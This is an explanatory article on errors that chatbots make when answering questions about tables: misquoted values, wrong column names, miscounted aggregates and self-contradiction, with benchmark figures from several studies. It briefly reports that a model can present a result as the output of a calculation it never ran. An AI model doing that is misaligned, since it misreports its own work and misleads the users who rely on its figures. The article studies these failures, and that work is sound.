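# How reliable are chatbot answers to questions about data? Wrong statistics, wrong column names and self-contradictory claims

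## What happens when a chatbot is asked about a dataset?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that replies to questions in ordinary language. Each of these runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People also use chatbots to answer questions about data. They paste in a table of survey answers or upload a spreadsheet of sales, then ask for a count, an average, or whether two variables are related.

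Researchers call much of this work table question answering. In *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) divide its questions into retrieval questions, which only require finding the right cell, and reasoning questions, which require further inference. Reasoning questions include any request for an aggregate, which is a figure that summarises many rows, such as a count, total, mean or correlation.

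A chatbot can compute an aggregate by reading the table as text or by writing and running a program. The table below is small enough to check by hand, which makes it easier to see where each method can go wrong. Each row is an invented household, with income in thousands of dollars and satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| region | income_2023 | income_2024 | satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 20 | 22 | 2 |
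| N | 30 | 31 | 3 |
| S | 40 | 38 | 3 |
| S | 50 | 55 | 4 |
| E | 60 | 59 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 77 | 5 |

The table's schema is the names and types of its columns. The region column holds text, and the other three hold numbers. The mean of income_2024 is 282 / 6 = 47, and the column's correlation with satisfaction is 0.98. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two columns follow a straight-line relationship, and in which direction. When r is near 1, the two columns rise together. When it is near −1, one falls as the other rises, and when it is near 0, they have little or no straight-line relationship.

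### Reading the table as text

In direct reading, the model answers from a table in its input and runs no code. The notation in *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on answering questions about complicated tables, puts this in one line:

answer = LLM(question + Serialize(table))

Serializing a table means turning its grid into a single string of text. In comma-separated form, the last household becomes `E,70,77,5`. Only the position of 77, after the second comma, marks it as the income for 2024, and the header that names the third column is six lines above. Other formats, such as JSON, can repeat the column name beside every value, which makes the link explicit but the text longer.

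The string then becomes tokens, the units in which a model processes text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says that a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and that different models can divide the same text differently. A name like income_2024 may therefore be several tokens. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the model produces a reply by predicting the next token and selecting one from its vocabulary. It repeats this until the reply is complete.

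This procedure never adds six numbers as a calculator would. The model may produce "47" at once, or it may first write out the six values, their sum and the division by six. Writing out the steps breaks the task into smaller predictions, but every number is still a prediction, and any mistake stays in the text that later tokens depend on. The correlation is a much longer calculation, requiring twelve deviations from two means, six products that sum to 105, and two sums of squares, 2,070 and 5.5, before the final step of 105 / √(2,070 × 5.5) = 0.98.

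Errors can arise before the model predicts anything. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can work with in one request, and *ASTRA* notes that even a medium-sized table can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Software may therefore pass only part of the table to the model. If it cut the example after the fifth row, correct arithmetic on the remaining rows would give a mean of 41. Layout can also cause errors, because merged cells and two-level headers lose some of their meaning when the table is converted to a string. *Toward Real-World Table Agents*, a 2025 survey, adds that direct answers are highly sensitive to the table's formatting.

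Once the table is in the input, the model can copy a value wrongly, take it from a neighbouring row or column, or skip a row in a list that should be complete. It can also quote all the values correctly and get the sum wrong. Its explanation of an answer may also not match the table.

### Writing and running a program

Code execution divides the work differently. The model receives the schema, and perhaps a few rows, and writes a program or a database query. A separate piece of software runs it on the data. In *ASTRA*'s notation:

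program = LLM(question + Schema(table))

answer = Execute(program, table)

*Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, describes how ChatGPT answers questions about an uploaded file. ChatGPT reads the first several rows to find the column names, the data types and the general shape of the data. When the user asks a question in plain English, ChatGPT writes Python code, runs it in an isolated environment and returns the result. For the mean in the example, the main line of code would be `df["income_2024"].mean()`, where `df` is the loaded table.

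The arithmetic is now exact and covers every row in the loaded table, so a file of a million rows need not pass through the context window. But the two formulas leave out the last step, in which the model reads the program's output as text and writes a reply about it. At this step, the model can still copy the wrong number or give it the wrong name, as it can in any direct reading.

Before that, the chatbot has to work out which column the question refers to. "What is the average income?" fits two columns of the example equally well, and according to *Toward Real-World Table Agents*, questions sometimes refer to a column only by implication. Zhou and colleagues cite a question about basketball rebounds after which the ball did not change possession. Answering it requires knowing that the header OREB stands for offensive rebounds. OpenAI's *Extracting insights with ChatGPT data analysis* advises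 users to name the columns in the request or, where the preview allows it, to select them.

The first rows also don't show what is in the last ones. Many spreadsheets end with a row of totals. If the example had one, a program that treated it as a seventh household would report a mean income for 2024 of about 81.

Other differences come from choices that the user never made. Suppose the satisfaction score in the last row were blank. A program that first discards incomplete rows gives a mean income of 41, while one that ignores blanks only in the column it is averaging gives 47. Neither produces an error message. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of repeated analyses of the same data, traces such differences mainly to data preparation: sorting, missing values, and which records to include. In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues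 (2025) give an example where the choice is a definition. Someone asks how budget relates to rating for low-budget horror movies, but the correlation depends on where "low" ends, which the question does not specify.

ChatGPT's Python environment also keeps variables from one request to the next. If an earlier request left the working table filtered to region S, a later request for "the mean" could return 46.5, the mean for that region only.

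The failure categories in *CausalVerify* (2026), a test of causal analyses by language models, include missing code, code that fails to run, code that computes an effect the reply never reports, the wrong coefficient, and a result on the wrong scale. A user can notice the first two without knowing the right answer, but is much less likely to notice the others.

A chatbot may also answer without running a program. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT uses Python for "some data-analysis tasks", so uploading a file does not guarantee that code produced the answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure, which it classes as rare, in which a model presents a result as the product of a calculation it never ran. The user sees no error message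 because no code ran.

### Names for the errors

Each wrong answer below concerns the example table.

| Wrong answer | What lies behind it | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of income_2024 is 46 | The model quotes the last value as 71 instead of 77 | Data referencing error (wrong value) |
| The mean of income_2024 is 41 | The model leaves out the last row: 205 / 5 | Data referencing error (omission) |
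| The mean of income_2024 is 48 | The model quotes all six values correctly but adds them to 288 | Calculation error |
| The mean of income_2024 is 45 | 45 is the mean of income_2023 | Misattributed figure |
| The mean of income_2024 is 52 | No data or computation led to the number | Fabricated figure |
| The mean of the column "income" is 47 | The table has no such column | Schema hallucination |
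| r = 0.98, so there is little relationship | 0.98 is close to the maximum | Self-contradiction |

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "data referencing error" in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* and measured how often models make these errors. The term covers citing content that does not match the table, including mixing up rows or columns, and omitting values from a part of the table that the answer needs in full. They treat calculation errors separately, so a model that quotes 22, 31, 38, 55, 59 and 77 correctly but adds them wrongly has not made a data referencing error.

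A misattributed figure is a real number with the wrong description. The same mistake can also involve a data referencing error, because that term describes the model's working, while "misattributed figure" describes its reply. For example, if the model copies the 2023 values while working out the 2024 mean, it makes a data referencing error, and the mean it reports is a misattributed figure. A program that averages the wrong column can produce the same misattributed figure without the model copying any values.

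A fabricated figure is one that no data or computation produced, which can be hard to establish. We know the 52 in the table above is invented only because the example stipulates it. Leaving out the first household instead of the last gives a mean of 260 / 5, which is also 52, so a program that skipped one row too many at the top of the file would print the same number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in papers by AI research agents, which are language models that work through many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. It records a number as "not found" rather than fabricated when no source for it turns up in the agent's files, since the agent may have computed the value and not saved it.

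Finding the number somewhere in the output also doesn't prove that it is right. In the example, 46.5 is both the median of income_2024 and the mean income_2024 of region S, so a reader who searched the output for 46.5 would find it whichever of the two the chatbot meant. To tell which is correct, the reader needs the number's provenance, the record of which data and which computation it came from.

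Schema hallucination means referring to a table or column that does not exist in the dataset. Paraphrase does not count, so "average income in 2024" is a fair description of income_2024, but "the income column" is a hallucination because no column has that name. If the chatbot is using Python, `df["income"]` stops the program with an error. The model may then retry with a column that exists, such as income_2023, and report a misattributed 45 with no visible sign of the failure. If the chatbot is reading the data directly, no program checks the name.

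Self-contradiction covers any claim that conflicts with the output or with another claim in the same answer. In the horror-movie example from Dutta and colleagues, the correlation is −0.1259, and "almost no relation" is a fair reading of it. The same words are wrong after a correlation of 0.98, even when the number is right. Dutta and colleagues also describe conflicts in which a plot suggests one conclusion and the output of the code supports another.

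### Figure, label and conclusion

These errors can affect the figure, the label or the conclusion. The figure is wrong in the answers 46, 41, 48 and 52. In the answer 45, the figure is a correct mean but the label is wrong. The label is also wrong when a reply attaches the right mean to a column called "income" or, in a case that Dutta and colleagues mention, mistakes months for years. In "r = 0.98, so there is little relationship", the figure and label are correct but the conclusion contradicts the figure. The conclusion in "r = 0.98, so higher income makes households more satisfied" is consistent with the figure but includes a causal claim, which a correlation across six households cannot establish.

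Recalculating a number is therefore not enough to verify an answer. Checking only the final answer is not enough either, because a wrong step often leaves it unchanged. A model that misquotes 77 as 71 will still correctly answer E when asked which region has the highest mean income in 2024. Even the fabricated 52 leads to the correct "yes" when the question is whether mean income rose from 2023 to 2024. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as when a model reads 22 as 23 and 31 as 30 and still gets a mean of exactly 47. Yang and colleagues give an example of a wrong step that didn't change the result, from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. While checking a claim about a table of scores, the model quoted 0.714 as 0.704, but it was comparing that score with 0.763, so the comparison came out the same.

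The hidden error matters as soon as someone uses the intermediate figure. A user who has correctly learned that region E is ahead of region S may next ask by how much. The answer from the table is 68 − 46.5 = 21.5, or $21,500. If the calculation uses the incorrect 71 from earlier in the conversation instead of 77, the result is $18,500.

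## How often do models misquote a table they can see?

The most detailed count comes from Yang and colleagues, who looked for data referencing errors (DREs) in a model's working as well as in its answer. They divide these errors into incorrect citation and omitted information. In their example of incorrect citation, a model looking for an actor's award gave "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", an entry in the organization column, instead of Best Supporting Actress. In their example of omitted information, a model listing a table's rows one by one skipped the row for October 23.

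The nine models tested had between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. (For Llama4-Scout, a Meta model that uses only part of its network for each token, the range counts only the 17 billion parameters in use at a time.) None of the nine is a leading model of 2026, and their error rates do not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Counting the errors

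Yang and colleagues had thousands of long responses, too many to check by hand, so they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge checked whether each quoted value exists in the table and belongs to the row and column that the response assigns it to. It also checked whether lists that should be complete are missing any items. Many of the responses came from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers split these responses wherever the word "Wait" appeared, a common sign that the model is about to recheck its work, and had the judge assess one segment at a time.

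The judge also received the correct answer, because without it the judge could make the same mistake as the model. One table of Olympic medals showed the Soviet Union's seven golds as "\*7\*". The model misread the 7 as the number of silver medals and concluded that the Soviet Union had won the most silvers. The judge, Sonnet 3.7, approved this reading when it had only the table. When it also had the correct answer, it reread the row and found that the Soviet Union had won three silvers and Sweden four.

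Because the judge knew the correct answer, it could have blamed every wrong result on a misquote. Its instructions were to ignore calculation errors, and in at least one case it explicitly did so. Three PhD-level annotators then reviewed 100 of its judgments and on average found 92.67% of them correct. That accuracy is enough to distinguish an error rate of 14% from one of 46%, but low rates are less certain. If the judge wrongly flagged three of every hundred clean responses, about half of a 5.71% error rate would be false alarms.

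Three metrics summarise the judgments:

DRE rate = responses with at least one error / all responses

Correct-in-DRE ratio = responses with an error and a correct final answer / responses with an error

DRE-in-Incorrect ratio = responses with an error and a wrong final answer / responses with a wrong final answer

### Error rates by model and task

The main comparison uses WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), a set of 4,344 test questions about tables from Wikipedia. The models received each table as JSON text.

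| Model | DRE rate | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.71% | 78.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04% | 77.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.18% | 75.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.56% | 43.32% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.29% | 76.10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.52% | 57.76% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 37.96% | 59.78% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04% | 49.47% |
| Llama4-Scout | 46.48% | 55.71% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models make fewer errors. Across families, size is a poor guide. Llama4-Scout, one of the two largest models tested, has the highest error rate, about eight times that of gpt-oss-20b. Llama4-Scout does not write out long reasoning before it answers, as reasoning models do, and the researchers ran a version compressed to 4-bit numbers, which may have made it less accurate.

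A model can get more answers right without quoting the table more accurately. Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on table questions, using rewards based on checkable answers. The training raised accuracy by 33 percentage points, but the DRE rate also rose slightly, from 17.56% to 19.29%.

The DRE rate also varies by task. Qwen3-8B's rate was 10.55% on TableBench, a mixed set of table questions, and 14.06% on SciTab, which asks whether a scientific table supports a claim. It was 18.45% on ToTTo, which asks for written descriptions of tables. The highest rate was 33.57%, on FinQA, which asks about financial reports.

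### Right answers with wrong steps

On WTQ, 46.89% of the Qwen3-8B responses with an error still ended in the right answer. The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the counts:

| Qwen3-8B on WTQ | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a DRE | 286 | 324 | 610 |
| Without a DRE | 3,065 | 669 | 3,734 |
| Total | 3,351 | 993 | 4,344 |

Some of the errors in the working for the 286 right answers were probably too small to matter, such as quoting 0.714 as 0.704 in the earlier example. The DRE rate also counts every error in the working, even one the model later corrects. The share of flawed responses that still gave the right answer varied with the kind of question. It was 65.57% on SciTab, where the answer is either true or false, and 13.43% on TableBench.

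The table also shows that responses with an error were right 47% of the time, against 82% for the others. This doesn't prove that the misquotes caused the difference, because a long or confusing table can lead to both a misquote and a separate reasoning mistake. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the DRE-in-Incorrect ratio, which measures how many wrong answers contain a misquote or omission, not how many were caused by one. For Qwen3-8B the ratio is 32.63% (324 of 993), so about two thirds of the wrong answers contained no such error.

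### Why rechecking often fails

Reasoning models can skip a row and fail to notice even when they recheck their work. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 rows and counted 16 firsts. The missing row was also a first place, so the correct answer was 17. The model rechecked several times and even changed its numbering to start from 0 instead of 1, but each new list had the same 19 rows. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model relying more on its own earlier text than on the table after a first error.

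In preliminary experiments, errors became less frequent when researchers increased the model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value. Attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The result suggests that the model gives the table too little weight at that moment, but the researchers did not test this at scale.

Telling the model to be more careful helped only a little. An added instruction to use only the table and not to "omit, miscite, or fabricate information" lowered Qwen3-8B's DRE rate on WTQ from 14.04% to 12.50% and raised its accuracy from 77.14% to 77.51%.

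### JSON, CSV or Markdown

The format of the pasted table makes a modest difference. For Qwen3-8B on WTQ, the DRE rate was 14.04% with JSON, 14.34% with Markdown and 17.54% with CSV. JSON's repeated column names cannot fully explain the difference, because Markdown names each column only once, as CSV does, and its rate was almost as low as JSON's.

Repeating the column names in every row can also reduce accuracy on some questions. *TABQAWORLD* (2026), a study of table questions over several turns, found JSON slightly more accurate overall than Markdown or LaTeX, a typesetting language. JSON did better on lookups but worse on calculations that follow an order across several rows, where the repeated names make each row longer.

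In larger models, the differences between formats nearly disappear on simple tables. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats. Answers matched the key exactly 80.8% of the time for CSV, 81.0% for Markdown and 81.2% for HTML. An exact match also fails when a correct number appears in a different notation, so these figures don't measure reading errors alone. Comparing only the numbers, with some tolerance, put all three formats between 94% and 95%. LaTeX had fewer exact matches, at 77.7%, mostly because of one model, Qwen3-235B.

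The ranking of formats changed on 515 real tables with merged cells and layered headers. HTML came first with 29.5% exact matches and CSV last with 26.6%, while LaTeX moved up to second. CSV and Markdown cannot record that one header spans several columns. *TeleTables* (2026), a test on tables from telecommunications standards, also found HTML best for most models, though Markdown came close while using 42% fewer tokens. Models did clearly worse with pictures of tables. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which accepts images, scored 77.2% from pictures and 85.6% from HTML.

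### Catching an error before the final answer

Because instructions and self-checks had little effect, Yang and colleagues added a critic, a separate model that looks only for data referencing errors. They used it in two ways.

In critic-based filtering, the model answers the same question eight times. The critic keeps the responses with the fewest errors, and the system then takes either a random answer or the most common answer from these. The critic can't reliably pick a single best response, because several responses can quote the table perfectly and still disagree after a mistake in the arithmetic.

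The researchers measured the effect mainly on questions where some of the eight responses contained an error and others did not. For Llama4-Scout on WTQ, filtering raised average accuracy on these questions from 57.02% to 69.89%. Taking the most common answer of all eight, without any critic, gave 64.06%, and combining the two methods gave 73.11%. Across all WTQ questions, filtering raised accuracy by less, from 56.22% to 62.93%.

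Rejection sampling intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing:

1. The model writes one segment of its working, up to the next "Wait".
2. The critic compares the segment with the table.
3. If it finds an error, the model discards the segment and writes a new one, with a limit of eight tries.
4. The model continues from the accepted text until it reaches an answer.

A misread value is therefore less likely to stay in the text and be copied later. Distill-Qwen-7B had the largest gain, rising 11.96 percentage points on TableBench, from 54.77% to 66.73%. Qwen3-8B, which made fewer errors initially, gained 1.80 points on WTQ and 0.43 on FinQA. Yang and colleagues conclude that these errors are largely avoidable, since the same model often quotes the table correctly on another try.

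However, the critic in these experiments was Sonnet 3.7 with the correct answer in its input, which no user has. A critic given the answer will check responses more closely when they reach a different one. Some of the gain may therefore come from having the answer rather than from better checking of the table. The researchers treat these results as an approximate upper limit.

For a more realistic test, they trained a small critic, Critic-4B, which sees the table, the question and the response but not the correct answer. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to imitate 2,000 of Sonnet 3.7's judgments. Then they used reinforcement learning on 5,712 more segments, rewarding the critic when its verdict matched the label. All the training segments came from Qwen3-8B's answers to WTQ questions.

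Critic-4B reached an average F1 score of 78.2% on segments from three models and three datasets. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged segments that contain an error, with recall, the share of errors that the critic flags. Half of the test segments contained an error, so flagging every segment would give an F1 of 67%. The untrained model scored 69.5%, only slightly better. The researchers also trained a version on artificial errors, such as a value swapped with its neighbour. It did well on familiar data but worse than the untrained model on cases such as FinQA and Llama4-Scout's responses.

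Rejection sampling with Critic-4B cut Distill-Qwen-7B's DRE rate on WTQ from 46.04% to 30.59%, and Qwen3-8B's from 14.04% to 10.08%. Accuracy rose by at most 6.89 points. A 4-billion-parameter critic can therefore help a larger model, but most of the errors remain.

### Filling in blanks in annual reports

WTQ tables are short and stand alone, whereas a company's annual report has many tables and text that refers to them. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) turned such reports into a test without writing any questions. They blanked out one number in a sentence from a report. The model had to restore it using the rest of the sentence, the sentences on either side, and the report's tables with the sentences that introduce them. The company's own figure was the correct answer.

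This works only if the blank has one right answer and the tables contain the information needed to find it. The researchers therefore chose numbers with a unit or scale, such as "million", and told the model whether to give, for example, a percentage or an amount. They kept a blank only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labelled it answerable. In a pilot, financial experts agreed with that label for 276 of 287 blanks. The other 11, almost 4%, had no answer in the tables.

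The main set has 2,406 blanks from 453 companies in the S&P 500, with about 19 tables per report. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Among small open models, Llama-3.1-8B restored 47.5% and Qwen3-8B 30.6%. If the main set contains as many unanswerable blanks as the pilot suggests, they could account for much of Claude Sonnet 4's 4.4% error rate. But the filter removed blanks on which the three models disagreed, and these were probably harder than average.

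The pilot shows most clearly which calculations fail, because experts classified them by hand. A lookup copies a single cell. A comparison uses one metric across periods or categories, such as sales growth. A two-metric calculation uses two, such as profit margin, and a complex one needs at least three metrics or several steps.

| Model | Lookup (212 blanks) | Comparison (58) | Two metrics (22) | Complex (8) |
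|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 34.5% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3% | 6.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

Models fail most often on complex calculations, but this result rests on only eight blanks. The main set adds just ten more, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro filled nine correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 eight and GPT-4.1 three. The pattern is less consistent elsewhere in the main set, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on two-metric calculations (96.3%) than on lookups (91.8%). For the main set, the researchers took each blank's type from the models that had answered it correctly, so the 20 blanks that no model filled correctly have no type.

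The lookup column is closest to what Yang and colleagues measured. The three strongest models failed on 3% to 6% of lookups, though a failure could mean choosing the wrong table or unit as well as misquoting a cell. Weaker models often made scale errors, such as writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting only the scale errors would raise Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Two models filled in one blank incorrectly because they ignored a mortgage. The blank was the price of a fund's 90% stake in a venture, which in turn bought a shopping center, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly calculated 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, without subtracting the debt first. A table showed that an owner with an 18.1% stake had a $7.2 million share of the debt. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided 7.2 by 0.181 to get the whole debt, about $39.7 million,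 subtracted it from the purchase price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million. Its answer, $20.2 million, matched the report.

### Leading models in 2026

The models in *FAITH* date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones comes from tests with other aims. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) studied why language models are bad at predicting one column of a table from the rest. To test whether the CSV format caused this, they added the correct answers to the table as an extra column. Claude Opus 4.6, without tools, only had to find that column among up to 60 others and copy it. It scored at or near the maximum at most table widths. Copying a column of short category codes is easier than finding the scattered decimals needed to answer a question, but the result makes it unlikely that a leading model loses track of columns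 in a clean CSV file.

Scanned pages are much harder for models to read. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, found that agents scored 16.1% higher in relative terms when they received the documents as structured text. Databricks, which published the test, also makes the conversion software. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 70 questions about scanned Treasury records and access to a service that converts pages to text. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, answered correctly in 64.8% of its attempts. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, affecting 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones.

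Some of these misreadings may have come from the conversion service rather than the model. But on very blurry scans, Gemini 3.8 Flash also looked at the page image in nearly all its attempts, and more than half of its answers were still misreadings. None of these tests measured how often a leading model misquotes an ordinary table in its working, so their results aren't directly comparable to the 5.71% for gpt-oss-20b.

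Asking again may help less with scans than it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Each agent tried each question three times, and in 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs it gave the same wrong number every time. Different agents often gave the same wrong number too. The correct answer to one question was a balance of $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 before the 407 is so faint that it looks like a 6. Of 30 attempts, 16 gave the figure with a 6 and 11 were right.

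The digit must be an 8, because subtracting withdrawals from receipts on the same page gives the figure with an 8, and so does adding up the balances of the states and territories. In seven other questions, the printed figure conflicts with the table's totals, and Tambi and colleagues found 30 failed replies in which the agent's own check had pointed to the right number but the agent still reported the printed one.

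## Why do counts and totals go wrong, and does running code fix them?

A lookup needs one cell of a table, while an aggregate needs every relevant row. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, writes that answering an aggregate question requires identifying everything relevant, extracting the right fact from each item, and doing the computation. Roig's questions concern documents, but the same steps apply to the rows of a table. To count the households in the example table with an income above $50,000 in 2024, a model has to check all six rows, keep the three that qualify and count them. If it misses one of the three, the later steps can't correct the error, and the answer is two.

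Small error rates build up over many rows. If a model handles each row correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets through six rows without a mistake 94% of the time, 100 rows 37% of the time, and 1,000 rows almost never. Real mistakes aren't independent, since a model that has skipped a row often skips it again when it recounts. Even so, the calculation shows how a model can be reliable on lookups and unreliable on totals.

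Missing a row affects some aggregates more than others. A count is wrong if even one qualifying row is missing, but a maximum stays right unless the missing row contains it. The effect on a mean depends on the value in the missing row. In the example, leaving out the last household lowered the mean income for 2024 from 47 to 41, but leaving out the one with 38 would raise it to 48.8.

Counting distinct values adds another difficulty, because the model must recognise repeats. The example table has six rows but only three regions. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, argue that attention is poorly suited to this task because it combines records by weighted averaging. A second "N" usually changes the result, but it should not change the number of regions. Repeats also cause errors when software splits a long table into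 parts and adds up the counts, because a region that appears in two parts is counted twice. A model can learn to approximate a distinct count on short inputs, but the approximation may fail on longer ones.

### Accuracy falls as the input grows

*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 28,136 questions covering 25 kinds of work with tables. The researchers sorted the questions of each kind into four groups by table length. GPT-5, GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 all became less accurate from the shortest tables to the longest. Longer tables may also come with harder questions, so the researchers ran a simpler test.

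The test adapts the common "needle in a haystack" exercise, in which a model must find one planted fact in a long document. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, does that exercise almost perfectly. For the table version, the researchers took 100 real tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns and asked for the value of a single cell. GPT-4o's accuracy was 81% at 50 rows and 5 columns, but 43% at 5 rows and 50 columns. Extra columns reduced accuracy more than extra rows did. Xing and colleagues attribute this to training on ordinary text, which runs in one direction. When software turns a table into a string, neighbouring values in the same column end up a whole row apart.

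Models that reason before they answer did much better on this test. GPT-5 found 92.0% of the cells, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5-Chat, a version that replies without long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, found 70.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 found 44.6%. These results are for single lookups in large tables, and any aggregate over those tables requires many lookups.

The order of rows and columns also affected accuracy, though it should have made no difference. Shuffling the rows lowered the four models' accuracy, and shuffling the columns lowered it even more, although the three leftmost columns stayed in place to preserve each table's meaning.

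Roig compared lookups and aggregates directly, using business documents instead of tables. In the test, called RIKER, a program writes leases, field reports and staff evaluations from a database of invented leases, sales agents and employees, so the correct answer to every question is known in advance. Some questions can be answered from one document, such as what the monthly rent in a lease is. Others require several documents, such as how many leases a landlord has or what the total rent is. Roig tested 33 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives the accuracy of four of them at three input lengths, measured in tokens.

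| Model | Question type | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | One document | 91.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| | Aggregate | 92.6% | 80.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | One document | 85.2% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| | Aggregate | 95.5% | 75.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | One document | 90.2% | 89.4% | 80.5% |
| | Aggregate | 85.5% | 61.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | One document | 86.6% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
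| | Aggregate | 87.5% | 51.9% | 46.9% |

At 32,000 tokens, three of the four models did at least as well on aggregates as on single facts. At 200,000 tokens, all four did 28 to 29 percentage points worse on aggregates. Accuracy therefore falls much faster on aggregates than on single facts as the input grows.

The longest input also has the most documents (637, compared with 110 in the shortest), so the test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of documents. Some of the failures were unfinished answers rather than wrong numbers. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B reached its output limit before finishing an answer on 13.3% of the aggregate questions, which Roig takes as a sign that the model was stuck in a loop.

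### Missing rows and unused rows

A model can get a total wrong because its input is missing some of the rows or because it fails to use the rows it has. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first problem with a table of 48,213 car listings and a question about the average price of Toyotas made after 2015. There are 1,284 such listings, far more than fit in an input of 2,000 tokens. Even if software picks only relevant rows, the model sees just a sample, whose mean may differ from the mean of all 1,284. A count is even less reliable, because the number of rows in the input depends mainly on how many fit.

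Researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 299 questions about tables with 10,000 to about 187,000 rows. When the model received as much of the table as would fit in roughly 24,000 tokens, it answered 9.0% correctly. The researchers then tested it with their own software, TableRouter, which computes statistics over the whole table and passes the relevant ones to the model. Accuracy rose to 35.8%, with inputs that averaged under 1,000 tokens, but nearly two thirds of the answers were still wrong. TableRouter recognises columns and conditions by matching words, so it can miss a paraphrase or misread a filter.

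Bolourani and colleagues studied the second problem by giving three models all the rows needed to answer 45 questions, 41 asking for a count and four for a sum. They then repeated the test with the same rows plus computed statistics.

| Model | Rows only | Rows and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B's 40-point gain can't come from extra rows, because the rows were identical. But the added statistic was sometimes the answer itself, so the test compares counting with something close to copying and doesn't show that statistics improve a model's reasoning. Even with the statistics, Qwen2.5-7B got nine of the 45 questions wrong. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, answered 39 correctly from the rows alone, so the weakness varies among small models.

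Song and colleagues found an even larger effect on questions that require computing a set-based aggregate, such as a distinct count, and then reasoning about it. Their software reads the same input as the model and keeps a two-kilobyte summary of the values in it. The software can estimate the number of distinct values from this summary, which repeated values don't change. In one test with a million records, the estimates were off by an average of 1.6%.

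On 174 questions, adding these estimates to the input raised accuracy by 63.2 points for a Qwen model and by 56.3 points for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Writing out the steps instead of answering at once raised the Qwen model's accuracy by only 2.3 points and lowered Gemma's by 6.9. Gemma could not reliably produce a correct count by reading, but it could reason from one. On a larger set of 3,969 questions, it answered every one correctly when it received the exact aggregates.

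### How much code execution helps

A program can produce the count that the model cannot. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes a test of this by Mathematica, an American policy research organisation, on the kind of analysis it does for government agencies. The 35 tasks used individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. Some required population estimates and others causal effects. In one condition, the models wrote Python code, ran it on the data and could revise it after seeing the output. In the other, they had to answer by reasoning alone.

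Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in an article also titled *Trusting your LLM*, found that accuracy on the descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92% across models when they used code. Accuracy varied more between models on the causal tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got all of the causal tasks right but missed some of the population estimates, even though causal analysis is often more complex. Without code, the errors were often large enough to change a decision.

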